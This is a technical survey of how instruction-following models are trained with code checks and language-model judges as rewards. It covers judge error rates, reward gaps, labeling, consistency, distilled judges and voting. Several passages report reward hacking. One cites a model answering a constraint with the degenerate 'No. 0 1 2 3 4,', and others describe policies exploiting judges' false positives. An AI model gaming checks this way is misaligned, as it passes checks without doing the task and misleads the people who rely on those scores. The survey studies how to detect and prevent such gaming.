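Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found similar behavior in much stronger models. They used a different benchmark, also called IFBench, which adds constraints to ordinary requests and checks them with code. When the added constraint was to include exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro responded only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". Three language models rated this response 2.00 out of 10 on average, compared with 9.33 for DeepSeek's answer to the same request without the constraint.

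They then trained five small-model setups with only code checks as the reward. The average share of prompts with all constraints met rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, but response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. A language model rated the quality, and its errors probably don't explain all of such a large drop. The trained models also did worse than the starting models in most comparisons on three benchmarks with broader criteria, which is consistent with the drop Peng and colleagues saw on CFBench.

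Yoon and colleagues propose a remedy, CALIF, that doesn't need a judge. It measures how probable each response would be under the initial policy if the request had no constraints. A response such as "No. 0 1 2 3 4," would be very improbable. Before training, the initial policy answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without them, and the probabilities of these two answers, averaged per token, set a lower and an upper bound. A rollout that passes at least one code check gets a small bonus if its probability is between the bounds. Above the upper bound, it gets no reward, because rewarding high probability alone led the policy to repeat phrases.

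With CALIF, quality stayed at 4.59, but the share of prompts with all constraints met rose only to 34.64%, less than half the gain from code alone. Some of the extra gain from code was probably not worth having, since it came from responses like the one above. CALIF takes much less compute than a judge, but it can't check a soft constraint such as tone.

When code and a judge disagree, the judge isn't always wrong. Dash and colleagues describe a prompt that asks for two science fiction books with their authors, in a response ending with "Happy Reading!" A response that lists *1984* and *Brave New World* passes the code check, but a judge asked about the whole response might reject the books as political fiction. That NO is a false negative when measured against the code's result, but the judge was applying the genre requirement, which the code doesn't check.

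### Dividing up a mixed instruction

Most systems have a language model sort the constraints into those to check with code and those to check with a judge. Peng and colleagues ask the model whether simple rules about words are enough to check a constraint, and Su and colleagues' system similarly separates rules about logic from questions of meaning. If the code that Su and colleagues' system generates still crashes after three repair attempts, the system uses a judge instead. This fallback doesn't catch code that runs but checks the wrong thing.

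A more direct test is to look for a response that the user would reject but the code passes, and one that the user would accept but the code fails. If either is easy to find, the constraint needs a judge, or it needs to be split into a part that code checks and a part that a judge checks.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a third option for constraints whose known answer can be worded in many ways. A language model extracts the relevant value from the response, and code compares it with the correct one. The extractor doesn't see the correct value, so it can't copy it. It must also return something that is in the response, such as a time or a name. If it returned "true" for "the response gives the right time", it would be acting as a judge, and the code would add nothing.

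Their system trains models to answer questions about images. In one test, the question was which part of a power plant uses coal and water to make steam. A response described the process at length and mentioned "the main heat exchange vessel", but never named the boiler. A judge gave it full credit, but the extractor found no answer, so the code gave it 0.

On responses written to earn undeserved credit, the false positive rate was 18.0% with the code comparison and 21.2% without it. On responses that never gave a final answer, it was 11.5% with the comparison and 15.1% without. The differences are modest, and accuracy on ordinary responses was about the same either way. However, a policy can find a false positive and repeat it thousands of times, so a small reduction may matter more in training than in a one-off evaluation.

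The following instruction needs all three methods:

"Write a short, friendly note telling a new tenant how to bleed a radiator. Number the steps and address the reader throughout. Warn that the water may be hot, say that the boiler pressure should be 1.5 bar afterwards, and end with the office's number, 555-0142."

| Constraint | Checker | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Code, after rewriting | Does the note have fewer than 100 words? |
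| Numbered steps | Code | Are there at least two lines numbered in order from 1? |
| Numbered steps | Judge | Does every numbered line tell the reader to do something? |
| Addresses the reader | Judge | Does every sentence address the reader in the second person? |
| Friendly | Judge | Is the tone of the note friendly? |
| Hot water | Judge | Does the note warn that the water may be hot? |
| Boiler pressure | Extraction, then code | Is the pressure given for the boiler 1.5 bar? |
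| Phone number | Code | Does the note end with 555-0142, ignoring final punctuation? |
| The task itself | Judge | Does the note explain how to bleed a radiator? |

Rewriting "keep it short" as "use fewer than 100 words" loses nothing if the person who wrote the prompt only cared about length. The instruction has to change along with the check, or a good 105-word note will fail for exceeding a limit that wasn't in the prompt. Rewriting is therefore practical for prompts that the designer writes, but less so for prompts collected from real users, because the model also has to learn to handle their vague wording.

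"Friendly" has no equivalent that code can check. Code could look for "please", but the word appears in some curt notes and is missing from some warm ones, and the policy would soon learn to put it everywhere. The judge's question still needs a clearer standard.

A keyword check for "hot" can't verify the warning. The warning will almost certainly include the word, but so does "Open the valve while the radiator is hot", which is close to the opposite of a warning. Similarly, a search for "1.5" would reject "one and a half bar" and accept "Don't let the pressure reach 1.5 bar." An extractor can handle both pressure examples if it returns the recommended pressure, or nothing when the note doesn't recommend one.

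The numbered steps need both a code check and a judge because a policy could pass the code check with almost no content. A note with the lines "1. Hello." and "2. Goodbye." followed by the phone number passes every check that uses code alone. It misses full reward only because it lacks the warning and the pressure and fails the judge's questions about the steps and the task. For the same reason, even an instruction with only hard constraints should have at least one judged criterion for the task itself.

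The results don't all have to go into one reward. *STAIF* (2026) uses code checks as the reward for hard constraints but handles soft ones separately through preference alignment, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. If a single all-or-nothing reward covers everything, it makes sense to run the code first. A note that is too long or lacks the phone number gets 0 regardless of the verdict, so there is no need to call the judge. If half the rollouts fail a code check, this halves the number of judge calls. With a fractional reward, the judge still has to run on every rollout, because each verdict affects the total.

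## Measuring how often the judge is wrong

No code can check whether a judge was right to call the radiator note friendly, so the most direct way to measure its error rate is to compare its verdicts with careful people's answers. It is best to do this before training, before the judge's mistakes affect the policy.

### Labeling a sample

The responses should come from the policy itself, sampled with the same settings as in training, because a judge that spots blatant failures may still miss the subtler ones this policy tends to make. For this reason, *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 3,486 verdicts on single criteria, used models' ordinary failures rather than responses written to fail. Deliberate violations, like those in *SEQUOR*, take less work to label, but they are probably easier to spot and could make specificity look too high.

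People then label each response YES or NO on each criterion, without seeing the judge's verdict. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this thoroughly for *IF-RewardBench*. They recruited 22 college students, who first had to pass a proficiency test. Two students labeled each response independently. An inspector spot-checked the labels, relabeled any item on which the two students differed, and discussed it until everyone agreed.

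The second labeler matters because individual labels are often wrong. Before discussion, the students' labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.67, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Since roughly three quarters of the labels were YES, this means the students disagreed on about one item in eight.

Errors in the labels can make a good judge look bad. Suppose that 746 of 1,000 responses meet a criterion, and the labelers mislabel 5% of the responses that meet it and 5% of those that don't. They will mark about 279 responses as failing, but 37 of those actually meet the criterion. A perfect judge would give these 37 a YES, so its measured specificity would be only 87%.

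The last step is to run the judge with the exact prompt and settings planned for training, and to count right and wrong verdicts separately for each type of constraint. Wen and colleagues found that judges had more trouble with subjective constraints, such as style, than with objective ones. For example, a judge with a sensitivity of 97% on content and 69% on tone would have an overall sensitivity of 90% if tone accounted for a quarter of the compliant responses.

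They also found that judges did worse on better responses. Error rates measured on the initial policy may therefore understate the judge's errors later in training, so it makes sense to repeat the measurement on fresh rollouts partway through.

Labels from stronger models are much cheaper than labels from people, but they are least reliable on soft constraints. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o's verdicts as labels in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* and checked 600 of them by hand. The weighted agreement was 90.9%, and most of the disagreements were about qualities like completeness, specificity and clarity. Pan and colleagues tested four models on 506 difficult items that people had labeled. The models matched the human label 96.6% of the time when all four agreed, but their majority vote matched it only 69.5% of the time when they disagreed.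 People could therefore concentrate on the disputed items, but they should also check some of the unanimous ones, because several models can make the same mistake.

### Why accuracy misleads

In *IF-RewardBench*, the responses followed 74.6% of the constraints. A program that always printed YES would be right that often but useless as a reward. The table compares this program with two invented judges on the same mix of responses.

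| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always YES | 100% | 0% | 74.6% |
| Lenient | 95% | 40% | 81.0% |
| Balanced | 80% | 80% | 80.0% |

The lenient judge is one percentage point more accurate than the balanced one, even though it approves three times as many failing responses. If 95% of the responses met the criterion, its lead would grow to twelve points without any change in either judge.

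Real judges tend to resemble the lenient one. Wen and colleagues report separate F1 scores for followed and violated constraints. The sensitivity and specificity below are estimates from those scores and the 74.6% share. They are approximate because each F1 score is an average over three kinds of instruction.

| Judge | F1, followed | F1, violated | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
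| Human | 0.923 | 0.744 | 95% | 68% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 95% | 59% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.865 | 0.455 | 93% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.840 | 0.251 | 93% | 17% |

All four judges recognize a followed constraint about equally well and differ almost entirely in how many violations they catch. By the same estimate, QwQ-32B has an accuracy of 78% and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct 74%. When Peng and colleagues used each of them to judge soft constraints in training, the resulting models scored 84.5% and 76.9% on IFEval. The judges' large difference in specificity may be part of the reason.

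### The reward gap

A single number can show how well the judge separates good responses from bad ones. If a YES earns a reward of 1 and a NO earns 0, a response that meets the criterion has an expected reward equal to the sensitivity. A response that fails it earns 1 only when the judge makes a mistake, so its expected reward is 1 − specificity. The difference is the average advantage of complying:

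reward gap = sensitivity − (1 − specificity) = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A perfect judge has a gap of 1. A judge that always answers YES or flips a coin has a gap of 0. A negative gap means that failing responses earn more reward on average than compliant ones. Unlike accuracy, the gap does not depend on the share of responses that comply, as long as the two rates stay the same.

Dash and colleagues measured both rates by sampling responses from their initial policy, having two judges assess them, and comparing the verdicts with the results of IFEval's exact code checks. Each judge assessed the constraints one at a time and also gave a single verdict on the whole response.

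| Judge | Verdict on | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | One criterion | 0.873 | 0.717 | 0.590 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Whole response | 0.477 | 0.662 | 0.139 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | One criterion | 0.860 | 0.712 | 0.572 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Whole response | 0.552 | 0.709 | 0.261 |

When GPT-OSS-20B judges one criterion, compliant responses get an average reward of 0.873 and failing ones get 0.283. When it gives one verdict on the whole response, the averages are 0.477 and 0.338, which makes compliant and failing responses much harder to tell apart.

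If the judge's errors on different rollouts are independent, the gap also equals how often it ranks a compliant rollout above a failing one minus how often it does the reverse. On a single criterion, GPT-OSS-20B gives only the compliant rollout a YES 63% of the time and only the failing one a YES 4% of the time. The rest are ties. On whole responses, it ranks the two correctly 32% of the time and reverses them 18% of the time.

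The figures for whole responses are probably low for two reasons. Errors accumulate when a single verdict has to cover several criteria, and a judge reading the whole response may reject it for a reason the code ignores, as in the example of the two science fiction books. That kind of rejection may still be useful in training.

The training results fit this explanation. With GPT-OSS-20B, verdicts on separate criteria produced a better model than verdicts on the whole response (84.20% versus 80.80% on IFEval), as the gaps suggested. With GPT-OSS-120B, whole-response verdicts did slightly better (85.58% versus 85.00%), even though their gap was less than half as large as the gap for separate criteria. A measured gap is less informative when the reference used to measure it is less reliable.

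These constraints are all hard, so the rates for tone or style may be higher or lower. Pan and colleagues' results cover more kinds of criteria, including some on style and quality. They report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, so doubling it and subtracting 1 gives the gap. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 84.4% on their easier items and 56.0% on their harder ones, for gaps of 0.69 and 0.12. GPT-OSS-120B's gaps were 0.79 and 0.52.

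These items are harder than a typical sample because Pan and colleagues dropped every item on which four judges agreed in a first pass. The labels come from models and matched human labels on 85% of a sample of 160. The gap on ordinary rollouts could well be larger than the one measured here, but a judge that does well on clear cases may be close to guessing on difficult ones.

### How many labels it takes

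For a measured rate *p* based on *n* labeled responses, the 95% interval extends about this far on either side:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 200 compliant responses and a measured sensitivity of 87%, the margin of error is 4.7 points, so the true sensitivity is probably between 82% and 92%. With 50 responses, the margin is about 9 points, which is small enough to identify a very poor judge but too large to choose between two similar ones.

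Estimating specificity requires a separate sample of failing responses. With 200 failing responses and a specificity of 72%, the margin of error is about 6 points for specificity and about 0.08 for the reward gap. Finding 200 failing responses takes about 800 labels for each type of constraint if three quarters of the policy's responses comply, and about 4,000 if 95% comply.

One way to save labels is to run the judge first and label a larger share of the responses that got a NO, since more of those will be real failures. The counts then need to be scaled back up. Suppose the judge gives 800 of 1,000 responses a YES and 200 a NO, and people label 200 from each group:

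| Judge's verdict | Labeled | Meet the criterion | Fail the criterion | Each label stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 200 | 180 | 20 | 4 responses |
| NO | 200 | 60 | 140 | 1 response |

In the scaled counts, the judge gave a YES to 720 of 780 compliant responses, a sensitivity of 92%, and a NO to 140 of 220 failing ones, a specificity of 64%. Without the scaling, the figures would be 75% and 88%, making a lenient judge look harsh. The margin formula assumes a simple random sample, so it does not apply directly to the scaled figures.

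Several rollouts for one prompt also provide less information than the same number for different prompts, because a judge that misreads a criterion is likely to misread it in every response to that prompt. The margin of error for 200 responses to 20 prompts can therefore be much wider than 4.7 points. A common way to estimate it is to draw many random samples of prompts, keeping all the responses to each, and see how much the error rate varies between samples.

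### Different judges make the same mistakes

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares five recent judges with human labels on 5,003 pairs of a response and a criterion from seven public benchmarks. Two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, are decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The other three are inexpensive general-purpose language models.

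Most of the pairs use rating scales, but two of the nine sets contain only yes-or-no criteria. One has 819 pairs from RiceChem, where teaching assistants marked whether chemistry students' answers contained particular points. The other has 406 pairs from HealthBench, where two to five physicians judged the behavior of a chatbot answering health questions. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the human label.

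| Judge | RiceChem | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 81.0 | 77.1 |
| Decider | 80.3 | 75.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.8 | 70.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76.1 | 79.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 79.2 | 76.4 |

Accuracy is probably less misleading than usual on the HealthBench set, because the set was sampled to balance replies that met all of their criteria with replies that met none. If half of the labels were YES, accuracies of 70% to 80% would correspond to reward gaps of about 0.4 to 0.6. HealthBench's criteria are closer to soft constraints than IFEval's, but the result is in the same range as Dash and colleagues' figures for one criterion.

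Rao and Callison-Burch then checked whether the judges were wrong about the same items. From each of the seven sets with rating scales, they took the 12 wrong answers in which Jev was most confident. The three language models gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). The expected rate was 50.3%, based on how often each model gave that answer to other items with the same criterion and human label. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated Jev's errors 94.8% of the time.

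The overlap was smaller on yes-or-no criteria, at least with the Decider. On HealthBench, the language models made the same mistake in 44.4% of the Decider's most confident errors, compared with an expected 24.8%.

This makes agreement between models weak evidence that a particular verdict is right. For example, *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured its judges against the majority vote of three stronger models. If a judge makes the same error as the majority, the comparison counts its verdict as correct. Pan and colleagues' figure of 96.6% for unanimous models is compatible with this, because unanimous verdicts can be right most of the time even though adding another model will rarely expose the wrong ones.

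### When people disagree

Many of these shared errors may be debatable. On the sets where several people rated each item, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items the raters disagreed on. The judges may have given the same answer as the minority of raters.

Three readers might easily split two to one over whether a note is friendly. A majority vote gives the note a label, but the third reader isn't necessarily wrong. Any verdict on such a note will disagree with at least one reader, so even an excellent judge will appear to make mistakes.

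Rao and Callison-Burch report some results separately for unanimous and divided items, which seems the best approach for soft constraints. Sensitivity and specificity on the unanimous items measure how well the judge handles clear cases. The share of YES verdicts on the divided items shows whether it is lenient or strict. A judge that returns YES for 90% of the notes that two of three readers found unfriendly is more lenient than most readers, even if none of those verdicts is plainly wrong.

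Pan and colleagues dealt with uncertainty differently, discarding any item on which the two models that made the final decision disagreed. This gives a benchmark cleaner labels, but the policy will still produce borderline responses during training, and the judge will have to score them.

If readers disagree on a large share of the responses, the criterion probably needs rewriting, because more labels won't settle which interpretation of it is right.

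### Whether the verdict stays the same

You can test the judge's consistency without labels by calling it repeatedly on the same input. When two identical calls give different verdicts on a clear case, exactly one is wrong, so the error rate is at least half the rate of disagreement. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, since a judge that always answers YES is perfectly consistent. Sensitivity and specificity already include the random errors that cause disagreement, so these errors don't need to be subtracted again.

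The simplest test is to repeat the same call and see whether the verdict changes. In five passes over RiceChem, about 3% of Jev's verdicts changed at least once, always on items where its average probability of a YES was between 0.4 and 0.6. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer twice on 71 of 82 items, but these came from the sets with rating scales, which allow more ways to differ than YES/NO does. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini reversed their choice about 14% of the time when picking the better of two responses. Their choices never changed on many questions, but were close to random on a few. An average flip rate can therefore be low even when a few criteria are very unstable, so checking each one separately is useful.

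Rewording the criterion is a harder test to interpret, because a verdict may also change by chance. One solution is to write several versions with the same meaning and call the judge at least twice with each. If two calls agree 95% of the time with the same wording and 87% of the time with different wordings, the wording accounts for the eight-point difference.

Feng, Meng and colleagues show in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) why the repeated calls are necessary. They sent a judge identical prompts but recorded them as different wordings. With two calls per supposed wording, a standard measure gave a wording effect of 0.041, although there was none. Their corrected measure, which compares separate calls much as the example above does, gave −0.005.

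Feng and colleagues also found that a judge can become more repeatable and more sensitive to wording at the same time. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and many developers set it to 0 to get stable verdicts. Lowering it from 1 to 0 for Qwen3.6-27B cut the chance that two identical calls disagreed from 35% to 0.6%, but raised the part of the disagreement due to wording from 1.1 to 5.4 percentage points.

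As a simplified example, suppose a judge leans slightly toward YES with one wording and slightly toward NO with another. At a temperature of 1, both wordings produce a mixture of verdicts. At 0, the first always produces YES and the second always produces NO. Someone who tests only one wording would see the same verdict every time and miss that it depends on the wording. Feng and colleagues studied choices between two responses, so the size of the effect may differ when the judge checks a single criterion.

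The order of the criteria matters only when the judge receives several in one call. Zhang, Li and colleagues compared judging the whole list in one call with judging each criterion separately, using two judges in eight combinations of judge, policy and subject. Using one call lowered accuracy and agreement between repeated calls, in seven combinations each. It also made the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, more likely to answer YES, especially for criteria early or in the middle of the list. The other judge, GPT-OSS-20B, changed much less. These results strengthen the case for separate calls, although the reference labels came from models.

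They did not shuffle the lists, so we don't know how often a verdict would flip if its criterion moved elsewhere in the list. Results from judges choosing between two responses suggest that repeating a call would not reveal the problem. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the judges listed, yet swapping the order of the responses changed its choice on 19% of the items in one benchmark and 37% in another. Swapping changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's choice on 3.5% and 2.0% of the items, respectively. A designer who has to put all the criteria in one call can test for this by shuffling the list several times and comparing each criterion's verdicts across orders.

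## Choosing, training and combining judges

Changing only the judge can double what a model gains from training. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions separately with each of five judges, keeping the criteria the same. The model scored 0.257 on HealthBench before training, 0.296 after training with the worst judge and 0.339 with the best.

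The best judge to train with was GPT-4o-mini, which also graded the benchmark. When GLM-5.3-Flash graded the same responses, the score of the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini fell to 0.308, and the policy trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 came first with 0.332. These judges rated each response from 1 to 5 against the whole list of criteria, so the differences between judges could be larger or smaller with YES/NO verdicts.

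A designer can prompt a large model, use one that reasons before answering, train a smaller judge, combine several judges, or ask one judge several times. These options differ in accuracy and in how much they slow down training.

### Size, reasoning and cost

A commercial model costs very little for a small training run. In *Autorubric* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash judged a 4-billion-parameter policy on prompts from AdvancedIF. Fifty training steps cost about $12, or roughly a tenth of a cent per rollout. At the same price per verdict, the roughly 1.4 million verdicts in *Replay Failures as Successes* would have cost less than $200.

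Time is often the tighter limit. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TinyJudge*, consider commercial judges impractical for training because providers limit the rate of requests. They timed several open-weight judges on their own hardware:

| Judge of the soft constraints | Time per response | Total training time |
|---|---|---|
| None (code checks only) | 32 ms | 6.9 hours |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 108 ms | 11.8 hours |
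| Qwen3-8B | 302 ms | 20.4 hours |
| Qwen3-32B | 360 ms | 23.4 hours |
| QwQ-32B | 412 ms | 25.8 hours |

A judge's speed seems to depend more on how much text it writes than on its size. Qwen3-8B took nearly three times as long per response as Qwen2.5-32B, a model four times as large, presumably because Qwen3 reasons before answering.

Reasoning seems to improve the verdicts. On soft constraints judged one at a time, QwQ-32B scored 83.9% on Zeng and colleagues' measure of agreement with human experts, compared with 75.8% for Qwen2.5-32B and 88.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That sample was small, but Peng and colleagues also trained a better policy with QwQ-32B as the judge than with a 72B judge that doesn't reason.

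Recent small models can do well on single criteria if the text isn't too long. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, compared 18 models' verdicts with human labels. On research reports averaging about 7,100 tokens, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, and Qwen3.5-9B had 88.1%. Those figures correspond to reward gaps of 0.89 and 0.76. On records of coding agents' work, which averaged 49,400 tokens, the best model, GPT-5.4, had 89.4%, but Qwen3.5-9B had only 71.6%.

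A recent 9B model may therefore be good enough to judge a text as short as the radiator note. However, the researchers removed criteria that depend on subjective preference, so the results may not apply to judging tone. An older model of similar size, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 51.6% on the reports, which is barely better than guessing.

Even a fairly large judge may not add much. Zeng and colleagues trained a 7B policy once on hard constraints alone and once on both hard and soft constraints, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. The average score over five benchmarks was 57.9% without the soft constraints and 57.3% with them. On CFBench, adding them raised the score by only two points.

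This seems inconsistent with Peng and colleagues' experiment, in which removing the judge lowered the CFBench score by 13 points. But the training data differed: their policy still trained on prompts full of soft constraints that earned no reward, while Zeng and colleagues' hard-only data had no soft constraints.

### Training a judge on expert verdicts

He et al. trained Llama 4 Maverick as a judge in two stages. They first trained it to imitate experts' written justifications and verdicts on about 5,000 prompts, then used reinforcement learning on about 14,000.

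In the second stage, the judge wrote its own justification and verdict for each criterion, and its reward was the share of its verdicts that matched the expert's. This reward depends only on the verdicts, whereas imitation also trains the judge to reproduce the expert's wording.

He et al. used F1 score to measure the judge's agreement with experts on separate data. The score rose from 0.515 before training to 0.656 after imitation and 0.728 after reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3-mini, the reasoning model that grades the AdvancedIF benchmark, scored 0.723. Training brought the judge level with a good commercial model, though both still make many errors.

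The agreement reward has the same weakness as accuracy, because a judge that almost always answers YES scores well when most responses comply. Giving more weight to the criteria that received a NO would reduce the incentive to default to YES, but He and colleagues don't describe doing this.

The method also takes a great deal of expert work. If the training prompts had as many criteria as those in the benchmark, the two stages used roughly 140,000 expert verdicts. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a version that takes less expert work, in which a strong model supplies the scores and explanations. The judge then goes through the same two kinds of training, but it also learns the strong model's mistakes.

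He et al. didn't publish benchmark scores for a policy trained with the original, untrained judge. They report only that this policy was more prone to exploiting the judge's weaknesses, with an example.

### Smaller judges with cheaper labels

Three other projects trained small judges without large numbers of expert labels. Peng and colleagues used distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's output. They collected six models' responses to about 130,000 instructions, had QwQ-32B assess them, and trained a 7B reasoning model on the assessments.

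Zeng and colleagues trained three judges of 0.6 billion parameters each, one each for constraints on style, structure and semantics (such as theme or stance). They chose these types after training a separate policy on each of seven types of soft constraint. Training on any of these three raised the CFBench score from 44% to 49% or 50%, while training on any of the other four raised it to between 45% and 47%. For the judges' training data, Gemini 3.0 Pro added a constraint to each prompt, several models answered, and Gemini labeled whether each answer met the constraint. During policy training, the judge for each type checks the soft constraints of that type, and code checks the hard constraints.

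Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Instructions are all you need*, avoided labeling responses altogether. Suppose one instruction asks for advice on bleeding a radiator, and another asks for the same advice in a friendly tone. A model answers both. The answer to the second instruction becomes an example of a friendly response, and the answer to the first becomes an example of an unfriendly one. The judge is a classifier that outputs *f*, the probability that a response meets the constraint. For each pair of answers, training minimizes

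loss = −log *f*(answer written with the constraint) − log(1 − *f*(answer written without it))

The method then uses the classifier's probability as the reward, without rounding it to YES or NO. GPT-4o wrote the constraints, so the method still relies on an outside model for the instructions.

The table shows each policy's CFBench score before training, after training with the small judge, and after training with a large one. The large judge is QwQ-32B in the first and last rows and Qwen3-32B in the middle row. The policies and training data also differ between rows, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

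| Small judge | Before | Small judge | Large judge | Scoring time, small and large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, one 7B model | 63% | 70% | 72% | 120 s on one GPU; 180 s on eight |
| Zeng and colleagues, three 0.6B models | 44% | 54% | 49% | 69 ms; 360 ms |
| Ren and colleagues, one 7B classifier | 36% | 42% | 46% | 0.2 s; 25.3 s |

Peng and colleagues' policy scored 68.4% on IFEval before training. After training, it scored 84.5% with QwQ-32B as the judge, 80.0% with the distilled judge and 77.1% with the same 7B model before distillation. The distilled judge therefore produced about 72% of the improvement that QwQ-32B did, and the undistilled model about 54%. Scoring with the distilled judge used a twelfth of the GPU time that QwQ-32B did.

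Zeng and colleagues' 0.6B judges agreed with Gemini 3.0 Pro more often than Qwen3-32B did (85.2% versus 79.5%), but this comparison favors them because Gemini also supplied their training labels. Specialization seems to explain part of the small judges' advantage. With 4B judges, the policy averaged 68.8% on IFEval and CFBench when each of the three constraint types had its own judge, and 66.8% when one judge handled all three. The specialized judges inherit Gemini's mistakes, and each new type of constraint needs another judge.

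Ren and colleagues' automatic labels are bound to be wrong sometimes, since a note can be friendly even if nobody asked for a friendly tone. To measure the effect, they trained the same classifier on human labels, which raised its accuracy only from 85.3% to 86.1%. The classifier may still learn to recognize conspicuous compliance, such as an explicit statement that the note is friendly, because that most clearly separates the two answers.

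The classifier is fast because it writes no text. In Ren and colleagues' tests, a policy trained with it scored 71.7% on IFEval, compared with 69.1% for one trained with Peng and colleagues' distilled judge. A policy trained with QwQ-32B judging each constraint separately scored 72.5%. For a long training run, the time the classifier saves could easily outweigh this small loss in quality.

### When voting helps

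Voting corrects errors that judges make independently. Suppose three judges each give a wrong YES to 200 of 1,000 unfriendly notes. If their errors are unrelated, all three are wrong about 8 notes (1,000 × 0.2³), and exactly two are wrong about 96 (1,000 × 3 × 0.2² × 0.8). The majority is therefore wrong about 104 notes, roughly half as many as each judge alone.

But suppose all three judges mistake every curt note that contains "please" for a friendly one. The majority vote is then wrong on all of those notes. In the table, each judge still makes 200 errors, some shared by all three and the rest independent.

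| Errors shared by all three judges | Errors by each judge | Errors by the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 104 |
| 100 | 200 | 131 |
| 150 | 200 | 158 |
| 200 | 200 | 200 |

Voting can also weaken the reward if the judges are usually wrong about one kind of response. QwQ-32B had an estimated sensitivity of 93% and specificity of 36% in the earlier calculation. With three independent judges like this, a majority vote would have a sensitivity of 99% but a specificity of only 30%, so the reward gap would fall slightly, from 0.29 to 0.28.

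Requiring a YES from all three would work much better for such lenient judges. Sensitivity would drop to 80%, but specificity would rise to 74%, giving a reward gap of 0.54. Errors the judges share would reduce this benefit too.

The same arithmetic applies when one judge votes several times on the same response. If the judge gives the right verdict 90% of the time on a particular note, the majority of three votes is right 97% of the time. If it is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time, and more votes lower that further.

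Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that repeated votes improved accuracy with diminishing returns. Each vote requires another call to the judge, and at a temperature of 0 the votes will nearly always be identical. If the judge answers in one word, the probability of a YES from a single call can provide much the same information.

Using different models makes the votes less alike, but not independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral toward another. The number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth depends on φ, the average correlation between two judges' errors:

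effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

With a correlation φ of 0.391, the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges were worth 3.51 votes, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

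Kohli's panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. On two related datasets, the panel did 6.5 and 2.5 points worse than its best member. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to the accuracy expected with independent errors, even when they could use the correct answers.

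Judging whether one sentence follows from another differs from judging tone, but Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar pattern with written criteria. On every dataset, the median verdict of three language models was less accurate than the best single judge, by up to 14.7 points.

A panel can still be useful when there are no labels to show which judge is best. Kohli's nine judges had an average accuracy of 67.5%, and their majority vote was 4.5 points more accurate than a randomly picked judge would be on average. With a labeled sample, it makes more sense to find the best judge first, then check whether a second one makes different mistakes.

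### Weighting judges and dropping disputed rollouts

Liu and colleagues got a worse result from averaging two judges' ratings than from using the stronger judge alone, because averaging gave the weaker judge equal influence. Training with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave a HealthBench score of 0.296, training with DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 0.338, and training with the average of their ratings gave 0.307.

Averaging works best when judges err in both directions, but their disagreements can be very one-sided. In later runs with GPT-4o-mini and a newer DeepSeek model, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.6% of the rollouts with large disagreements. One response said that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow could be overridden, although an essential criterion required the opposite. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 out of 5 and DeepSeek rated it 1.96. The average is about 3.5, which is still fairly high for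 a response that clearly violates an essential criterion.

Liu and colleagues made two changes. They gave more weight to a judge that was confident, as measured by the probabilities it assigned to the ratings from 1 to 5:

weight = 1 / (1 + variance of the rating)

A judge that puts all its probability on a rating of 4 has a variance of 0 and a weight of 1. One that splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4 has an expected rating of 3, a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.5. The reward is based on their weighted average of 3.67 instead of the plain average of 3.5.

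They also dropped disputed rollouts. For HealthBench, if a rollout's two ratings differed by more than 1.2 points, they replaced its reward with the average reward of the undisputed rollouts in its group, which gave it an advantage of zero.

| Reward | Gemini and DeepSeek | DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Better of the two judges alone | 0.338 | 0.339 |
| Plain average | 0.307 | not reported |
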